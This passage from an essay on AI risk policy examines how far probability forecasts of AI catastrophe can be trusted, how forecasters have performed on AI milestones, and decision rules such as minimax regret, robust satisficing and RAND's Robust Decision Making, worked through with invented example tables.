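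The steps may also depend on one another. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, as the blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to survive the later ones.

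The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models.

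Even the form of the question can greatly change the answer. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. titotal thinks people anchor on whatever numbers they have in mind, and notes that at least one of the answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The respondents were members of the public, so the result does not show that experts are as easily swayed, but it is a good reason to check how a survey worded its question.

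Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate AI risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high estimate can signal commitment in AI safety circles. They admit there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave those aside because people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and so should have to defend them.

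Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience against catastrophe and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, can be useful if the milestone is clear. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought performance on those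 exams gave policymakers very little information.

### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers let two people see how much they disagree and what would reduce the disagreement.

Her illustration supports this better than she may have intended. She imagines one person who gives an AI catastrophe a one in a million chance and another who gives it 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second expects the attack and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. But the first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a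 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies at least a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only called a catastrophe "extremely unlikely".

Hickman also argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because we can see who keeps getting AI progress wrong and trust them less. And she likes being able to watch estimates change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. During the same weeks, newspapers published confident articles saying that Russia would not invade.

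The Ukraine case is weaker support for long-range estimates, because forecasters could watch troops gather and everyone knew the outcome within weeks. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 has neither advantage. Hickman makes a stronger point when she asks Narayanan and Kapoor to be precise too: if restricting AI would increase the risk, by how much, and if a policy should suit a range of estimates, which range?

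Readers of AI Snake Oil made a related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. One reader accepted that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to do so if the risk is high.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a cruder version of the mistake, the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which he defines as inferring that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that we should press ahead. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would know almost nothing about what it was going to do, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

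Narayanan and Kapoor favour some precautions, so they do not commit this fallacy. But they treat having no restrictions as the default and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Their critics think that allowing a company to impose a risk on everybody needs a justification too. The dispute is about what governments owe to whom, so no forecast can settle it. The two sides agree on more than it seems, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and both they and Hickman want forecasters to give their reasons.

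### What a forecaster's record can test

A forecaster's record on enough questions can show how well calibrated they are. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score takes account of both. For a single question it is

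(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Suppose Ann gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the first and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the second, an average of 0.065. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

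Suppose Ann gives an AI catastrophe this century a 1% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Each has answered 100 short-range questions, and both have an average score of 0.15. Their records give us no reason to prefer either estimate.

Adding the catastrophe question barely helps. If the century passes safely, Ann scores 0.0001 on it and Ben 0.01, which separates their averages across 101 questions by about 0.0001. Ben could improve his average by seven times that much by saying 70% instead of 60% on one ordinary question about something that then happens.

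A safe century would also be weak evidence about who was right. Ann gave it a 99% chance and Ben gave it 90%, so someone who started out undecided between them should end up only 52% confident that Ann was right. To favour her by 20 to 1, they would need about 32 independent cases like this one, all safe. A catastrophe would favour Ben by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use to the planners.

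Forecasters could practise on other rare events, but they would need a great many. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. The chance of that result was 37% if the forecaster was right, and 90% if the true chance of each event was only 0.1%. The result is therefore consistent with both 1% and 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show that accuracy scores barely detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks. The first always gives the true probability. The second also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by so little that their average Brier scores differ by about 0.0000003. If the forecasters answer different questions, luck creates much larger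 differences, so it takes about a trillion questions for the better forecaster to reliably score better. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more harshly, it takes about a hundred million.

The conclusion that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck in their scores cancels out. By a similar calculation, detecting the exaggeration with the Brier score would then take roughly 80,000 questions, of which about 800 concern events with a true probability below 1%. An institute could collect 800 forecasts of rare events such as bank failures and dam collapses, but the result would show only that someone is good at forecasting those kinds of events. The missing reference class is the bigger problem for AI, and asking more questions does not solve it.

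The logarithmic score also gives cautious forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities, because anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Researchers have now scored several sets of AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

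The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy.

The institute's later panel, which Murphy and colleagues set up, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts and also surveys superforecasters and the public. Narayanan is one of its authors, in keeping with the view that AI milestones are worth forecasting. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

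Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with the results. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Todd chose these examples himself, so they are not a full scoring of the panel, but he includes his own failures.

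The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters graded their own work, and the figure depends on how they average. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they preferred to average by category first. They also reported that their timelines had lengthened during 2025. By October 2026, Todd put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which made *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he examined.

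A fourth set of forecasts comes from 421 people, mostly junior and worried about AI, who answered a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. They predicted the results of most technical tests well but underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did.

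| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did | Too slow |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024 | Superforecasters $4.50, experts $3.50 | $7.50 | Too optimistic |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score on a software test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
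| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Survey about 2025 | Best score on a cybersecurity test, Cybench, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Survey about 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Survey about 2025 | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

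Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. This pattern is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because the same improvements in AI models raise many scores at once. Four mistakes about four tests may really be one mistake. Better methods have not removed the problem so far. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

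The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. These results do not support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI progress have also underestimated the danger.

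The track records can still help with part of the estimate, because they are evidence about the pace of AI. The panel's figures for the risk of catastrophe are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If past errors persuade this person to raise that chance to 60%, the overall risk rises to 6.8%. But the records don't test whether the risk under rapid progress is 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

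### Risk with and without a measure

Even a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe might not be the number a planner needs. A reader of AI Snake Oil explains this with asteroids. If we were sure we could deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need the means to deflect them. The planner needs to know the risk without the defence. This is easy to define for asteroids, because they come whatever we do.

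There is no obvious version of the future in which nobody works on AI safety, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to satisfy customers who want products that do what they ask. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, the number normally allows for the precautions that the forecaster expects. One forecaster might give a low number because they think AI is harmless, and another because they trust governments to act in time. The second forecaster's estimate is not an argument against acting, because it assumes that governments will act.

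Planners would do better to ask for two forecasts, one with the proposed measure and one without it. The difference between them can still mislead. In Alexander's example, the economy may be worse if the Democrats win an election simply because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a government might introduce strict AI rules because a dangerous incident has just occurred, and forecasters might correctly expect more harm in futures with strict rules than without them. To estimate the rules' own effect, forecasters have to hold the incident fixed and change only the rules.

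### Ranges instead of single numbers

People who distrust single numbers can give a range. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities or, more generally, of probability distributions. The person thinks the evidence allows every member of the set and declines to choose between them. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 10% is claiming that it is less likely than rolling a six on a die and more likely than one in 10,000, but is making no claim about whether the probability is above or below 2.5%.

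A range can show how much evidence an estimate is based on. You might give heads a 50% chance both on a coin you have tossed a thousand times and on a bent coin you have never tossed. With ranges, you could say 49 to 51% for the first and 20 to 80% for the second.

Alexander instead says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But the number depends on how we divide the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about AI could give "AI causes extinction" 50% because it either will or won't. If they distinguish between extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster, the same reasoning gives extinction 33%. A range from 0 to 100% avoids this arbitrary choice but gives no information about how likely extinction is.

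Many people's opinion is probably a range. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules assume a single true belief and reward a forecaster with a range of estimates for reporting the average. Suppose someone finds three accounts of AI risk equally credible, and these imply probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 10%. The average is 3.4%, but the median is only 0.2%, which may be closer to what the person would call their belief. The break-even rule should still use the average, because the expected loss has to include the case where the third account is true. Someone with imprecise probabilities has no grounds for calling the three accounts equally credible, so they keep the whole range.

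An estimate given as a range can still be overconfident. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and says there is a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If he had said "5 to 20%", he would have been just as wrong. Someone who knows very little should extend the range downwards as well as upwards, and be able to justify both ends.

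Another problem with ranges is that evidence may not narrow them. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% to 10%, and researchers then observe something ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. By the ordinary rules of probability, the range becomes about 1% to 53%. The person has learned something important, but their range is now much wider. Someone who began with 0 to 100% would still have that range, whatever they observed.

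The most serious objection to using a range is that it often doesn't settle the choice. With the break-even point at 2.5%, preparing looks like a waste at 0.1% and clearly worthwhile at 10%, so a planner whose estimate spans that range can't tell whether to prepare. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga gave an example in which this indecision looks irrational. One bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with any single probability would want at least one of the bets, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But a person whose range runs from 10% to 80% has no definite reason to take either, and may turn down both.

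Defenders can answer that someone who sees both bets coming should judge them together, and that a planner with poor evidence should not get a precise answer. A range still settles some choices. If the preparation in the earlier example cost 0.02 instead of 1, it would break even at a probability of 0.05%, so anyone whose range starts at 0.1% should prepare. If it cost 5, it would break even at 12.5%, so anyone whose range stops at 10% should not. When the break-even probability falls within the range, the planner has to either narrow the range or adopt a further rule for choosing.

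## Rules for choosing a plan when probabilities are disputed

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a plan when a range of probabilities does not determine which plan is best, and some of these rules use no probabilities at all. The rules often lead to different choices even in a small problem, so it helps to apply them all to the same one.

### Three plans and three futures

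Suppose a government is preparing for transformative AI, which may arrive early, late or never. It could "bet on early" by spending heavily now on defences against the AI systems it expects within a few years. It could "wait" and spend nothing yet. Or it could "build capacity" by hiring experts, drafting laws and securing a few data centres, so it can act faster later. The losses below are invented. Each includes the plan's cost and the harm it fails to prevent, so lower is better.

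| Plan | Early arrival | Late arrival | No arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 65 | 25 | 10 |

"Bet on early" does badly if AI arrives late, because the defences are out of date by then.

The government can first drop any plan that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. For example, a slower version of "build capacity" that lost 70, 30 and 10 could be dropped, since the original loses 65, 25 and 10. Dominitz and Manski (2025) say in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers accept this step. Choosing among the remaining plans is the hard part. Dominitz and Manski think there is no single best way to do this, only reasonable ones, because different plans are best in different futures. In this example,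 "bet on early" is best if AI arrives early, "build capacity" if it arrives late, and "wait" if it never arrives.

### The worst loss and the largest regret

A very cautious government could compare only the worst possible loss under each plan. That loss is 60 for "bet on early", 100 for "wait" and 65 for "build capacity", so the government would choose "bet on early". Decision theorists call this rule maximin because, if we count benefits instead of losses, it maximises the minimum benefit.

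A government that follows maximin compares only the worst loss in the table for each plan. By choosing "bet on early" over "build capacity", it reduces its worst loss by 5, but it loses 35 more if AI arrives late and 40 more if AI never arrives. It would make the same choice even if it thought the chance of early arrival was one in a million.

Another rule uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. If AI arrives early, "build capacity" loses 65 and the best plan loses 30, so "build capacity" has a regret of 35.

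| Plan | Early arrival | Late arrival | No arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 0 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 70 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 35 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest regret would therefore build capacity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule, minimax regret, with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. They differ most clearly when a disaster is unavoidable. If early arrival caused a loss of 200 whatever the government did, all three plans would have the same worst loss, and maximin would give no guidance. Minimax regret would still favour building capacity, because no plan would have any regret in that future and building capacity would have the smallest maximum regret, 10, across the other two futures.

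Minimax regret has the odd feature that adding an option can change the government's choice among the existing ones, even if it rejects the new option. Suppose an official proposes a crash programme that loses only 5 if AI arrives early, but 90 if it arrives late or never. The best possible result under early arrival is now a loss of 5 instead of 30, which raises the regret of "build capacity" there from 35 to 60. The largest regret of "bet on early" is still 50, and that of the crash programme is 90. The government would therefore reject the crash programme but switch from "build capacity" to "bet on early".

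### Expected loss and ranges of probability

If planners have rough probabilities, they can compare expected losses. To keep the arithmetic short, we can set late arrival aside. Let p be the probability of early arrival, so that the probability of no arrival is 1 − p. The expected losses are:

- bet on early: 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p
- wait: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p
- build capacity: 65p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 55p

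"Build capacity" beats "wait" if 10 + 55p < 100p, which means p > 10/45, or about 22%. It beats "bet on early" if 10 + 55p < 50 − 20p, which means p < 40/75, or about 53%. "Build capacity" is therefore the best of the three plans when p is between about 22% and 53%. Two officials who put the probability of early arrival at 25% and 50% can agree on this plan without agreeing on the forecast, but officials who put it at 10% and 60% would choose different plans.

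The "build capacity" plan does better when late arrival is included again. If late arrival has a 40% chance, building capacity beats waiting whenever early arrival has any chance, and it beats betting on early arrival if that chance is below about 51%.

Officials who can agree only on a range of probabilities could use maximin expected utility, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. They would find each plan's highest expected loss across the range, then choose the plan for which that figure is lowest. If late arrival is again set aside, they would choose a different plan for each of three ranges.

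| Range for early arrival | Bet on early | Wait | Build capacity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10% | 49.8 | 10 | 15.5 | Wait |
| 10 to 40% | 48 | 40 | 32 | Build capacity |
| 10 to 80% | 48 | 80 | 54 | Bet on early |

The choice depends only on the ends of the range. If the lower end is 10%, the government should wait when the upper end is below 22%, build capacity when it is between 22% and 69%, and bet on early when it is above 69%. If the officials cannot rule out any probability for any of the three futures, the rule is the same as minimising the worst loss.

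The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that this gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. In the bottom row, "build capacity" has the lowest expected loss for probabilities from 22% to 53%, a larger part of the range than for either other plan. The government still rejects it because it would do so badly near 80%.

### Robust satisficing

Researchers at RAND who work on deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that gives an acceptable result in the most futures instead of looking for the best result. The government first has to decide how large a loss it would accept. It can then count the futures in which each plan stays within that limit.

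| Largest acceptable loss | Bet on early | Wait | Build capacity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Bet on early |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Build capacity |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wait |

Each of the three plans comes out best under some threshold, so an official who already favours one can look for a threshold that selects it. Mogensen and Thorstad found no explanation in the RAND literature of how to set the threshold, and they presume that decision-makers have to choose it themselves. The government should therefore set the threshold before it sees the results, and base it on something unrelated to the plans, such as the largest loss from which the country could recover.

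Counting the futures in which a plan fails ignores how badly it fails. With a threshold of 30, a loss of 31 counts the same as a loss of 100. Planners who use this rule should look at the size of the failures as well as their number.

### Robust Decision Making

All these rules start from a finished table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that somebody must first think of the plans, list the futures and work out what each plan would do in each of them, and that decision theorists offer little advice on how. Robust Decision Making, which RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, is mostly a method for this earlier work. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, the analysts go through four steps:

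1. The decision-makers agree on their goals, list the plans they are considering, and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts build a computer model of how a plan performs under given assumptions, and run it with hundreds or thousands of different combinations of assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find the conditions that distinguish the runs in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
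4. The decision-makers revise the plan to cope with those conditions, or decide that the improvement is not worth the trouble. They then repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

In this approach, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, rather than first predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, as is usual. They need the model only to show what would follow from each set of assumptions, not to predict what will happen.

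The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method to test its 2005 plan. Cities were replacing farmland in the region, and the agency intended to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%. It had not considered climate change. In 2007, RAND analysts tested the plan up to 2030 in 200 cases, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

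The analysts varied six uncertain factors and found that the plan failed mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports by more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should do reasonably well.

The agency then asked what it had to do at once and what it could leave until later. The analysts tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in only about 30 cases. The agency chose a plan that also expanded recycling and stored more surplus water for dry years. That plan failed in 25 cases. Making every improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have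 been the hardest option to carry out.

Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see when the old plan would fail. But Lempert and his colleagues are reporting on a method they developed, and the drop from 120 failures to 25 happened in their model, so it is not yet evidence that the region will have enough water.

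Knowing when a plan fails also makes the forecasters' job easier. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year, so the analysts worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs fall short. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the future was to be "too dry", instead of forecasting the region's climate in detail. However, "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, and the same threshold may not suit a different plan. A government considering an AI defence with a three-year lead time could likewise ask forecasters only for the chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years.

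### What analysts have done for AI

No one seems to have fully applied Robust Decision Making to AI policy yet. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for a new consultancy or software project, describes this kind of modelling as a blind spot in AI governance. The consultants would generate tens of thousands of futures, which might differ, for example, in whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, and whether the American government has stockpiled chips. Policy organisations could then find out which events would wreck their plans. However, organisations using the same model could all make the same mistakes.

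The proposal's expectation of no major hurdles in applying the method to AI seems optimistic. The water agency's analysts could build on an established understanding of how rain becomes water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how a company's training methods or a government's rules affect the chance that AI escapes control. If a model leaves out the way a plan would fail, running the model ten thousand times will not reveal that failure.

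Other work on AI uses the same ideas without the simulations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. It also advises finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Knowing this helps in choosing a rule, because simulations that vary the factual assumptions cannot settle a dispute about how bad an outcome would be.

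In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a regulator who must decide how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The regulator has to decide before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ, for instance, in how productive the research is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. The regulator chooses fixed shares by minimax regret, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for someone who knew which possibility was true.

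In ten of the 13 cases, safety research does not make AI more capable, and the regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points, so the regulator loses very little by not knowing how productive the research is. When safety research does make AI more capable, the regret is between 7.2 and 10.7 points across the versions of the model that Gan tried. A regulator who can fund only one study should therefore probably study how much safety research speeds up AI development.

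*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also examines whether a regulator can guarantee, even in the worst case, that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays below about 1% and that AI is delayed by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. With all computing power devoted to safety research, acquiring that knowledge would take at least 17.2 months if the research is as productive as Gan assumes. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay allows 30 months. The regulator can therefore guarantee both only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed.

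If the regulator cannot rule out a lower productivity, no plan can guarantee both promises. So worst-case planning needs evidence for excluding the very worst cases, much as an expected-loss calculation needs evidence for its probabilities. Gan took many inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results show how the promises depend on one another but do not estimate the danger.

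### Whether counting futures smuggles in probabilities

The usual argument for robustness is that a plan that is best on the planner's preferred estimate could be disastrous on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. A planner should therefore prefer a plan that does acceptably on most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad find this argument appealing, but they ask what "most" means.

A range from 10% to 80% contains infinitely many probabilities, so a planner can say that a plan does well on most of them only by giving weights to different parts of the range. If the weights represent how likely each estimate is to be correct, the planner can average the estimates into a single probability, which is 45% if the weights are equal. The planner has then committed to a probability after declining to name one because the evidence was too poor.

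Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the planner could deny that any single estimate in the range is correct. Some philosophers think that when evidence is vague, the right opinion is also vague, and the whole range expresses that opinion. The weights would then measure how much of the planner's opinion supports a plan, and would not be probabilities. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether this will convince people. They note that researchers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one.

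The reply also fails when planners count futures, as RAND's analysts usually do, because exactly one future will happen. With a threshold of 30, "build capacity" is acceptable in two futures out of three. Choosing it for that reason is the same as giving each future a probability of one third and maximising the chance of an acceptable result. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is harder here to answer the charge that the method relies on hidden probabilities.

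The count also depends on how planners divide up the futures. Suppose the government splits early arrival into three futures, in which an American company, a Chinese company or a criminal group gets the AI first, with the same losses in each. "Bet on early" is now acceptable in three of the five futures and "build capacity" in two, so the choice switches to "bet on early" only because the government divided the futures differently.

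Planners can answer much of this by working out which probabilities their choice depends on. At a threshold of 30, "bet on early" is acceptable only if AI arrives early, and "build capacity" is acceptable if AI arrives late or never. "Build capacity" is therefore more likely than "bet on early" to give an acceptable result whenever the probability of early arrival is below a half. It is also at least as likely to do so as "wait", which is acceptable only if AI never arrives. The government only has to defend a probability of early arrival below a half, which many forecasters would accept. It can state that assumption openly, without claiming that the three futures are equally likely.

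The water agency's figures need the same check. The number of failures the analysts found depends on how many wet and dry futures they included. But if the new plan failed only in futures where the old one also failed, it would be at least as reliable under any weighting of the futures.

### Why settle for an acceptable result

A planner who accepts the case for robustness could still look for the best plan. In the 1960s, the management scientist Martin Starr proposed choosing the plan that is best across the largest share of the probabilities under consideration. If late arrival is set aside and the probability of early arrival is between 10% and 80%, "build capacity" is best across 31 percentage points of that range, "bet on early" across 27 and "wait" across 12. Starr's rule therefore favours building capacity without any threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why a planner should accept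 a merely satisfactory result instead.

The best-known defence of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time make decisions. A person looking for a flat may sensibly take the first good one, because seeing them all would take months. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that similar reasons can justify testing a sample of futures instead of every possible one. But this defence no longer applies once the analysts have compared all the plans, because they have no further search to cut short.

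Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better defence of robust satisficing from voting theory. They treat each probability in the range as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter backs only its favourite plan. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every plan it finds acceptable, and the plan with the most approvals wins.

Voting for a single favourite can split the vote between similar options. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30%, and the tax wins although most voters prefer the combined policy. The same can happen to the government's plans. Suppose the government adds a second version of "build capacity" that loses 62 instead of 65 if AI arrives early, and 12 instead of 10 if it never arrives. The original is now best across 18 points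 of the range and the new version across 14, so "bet on early" wins because it is best across 26.

Approval voting avoids this. If an expected loss of 40 or less is acceptable, the original version of "build capacity" is acceptable across about 45 points of the range, and the other two original plans across 30 each. Adding the second version changes none of these figures. This matters for planning because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

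The argument works only if the threshold stays fixed when the list of plans changes. RAND's researchers usually define an acceptable result as one with little regret, but regret depends on the list, as the crash programme showed. They prefer regret because decision-makers want to avoid plans that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold is more important, particularly for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, no plan would have any regret, but we would still call it a catastrophe.

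They do not claim to have settled the matter. Other voting methods might do better than approval voting without needing a threshold. No one can yet point to a record of success, because the methods are recent and the decisions concern the distant future. The studies that Mogensen and Thorstad mention examined how people use and perceive RAND's tools, not whether their decisions turned out well decades later.

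Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest that planners could set a minimum acceptable result and choose among the plans that meet it on other grounds. In the three-plan example, the government might decide that it could not recover from a loss above 80. That would rule out "wait", which loses 100 if AI arrives early. If late arrival is set aside, "build capacity" then has the lower expected loss of the two remaining plans unless the probability of early arrival is above 53%. The government would still have to show that early arrival is likely enough to take seriously.

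## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The government with three plans had to pick one, but most planners can divide their effort. A foundation can pay for both safeguards that will help only if transformative AI arrives by 2028 and university posts that will produce little before 2035. It has to decide how much to spend on each.

The most probable date does not automatically deserve the most money, because the same effort may do much more good if AI arrives on one date than on another. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does, given that a particular future occurs. The weight of a date is therefore

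weight = probability × leverage.

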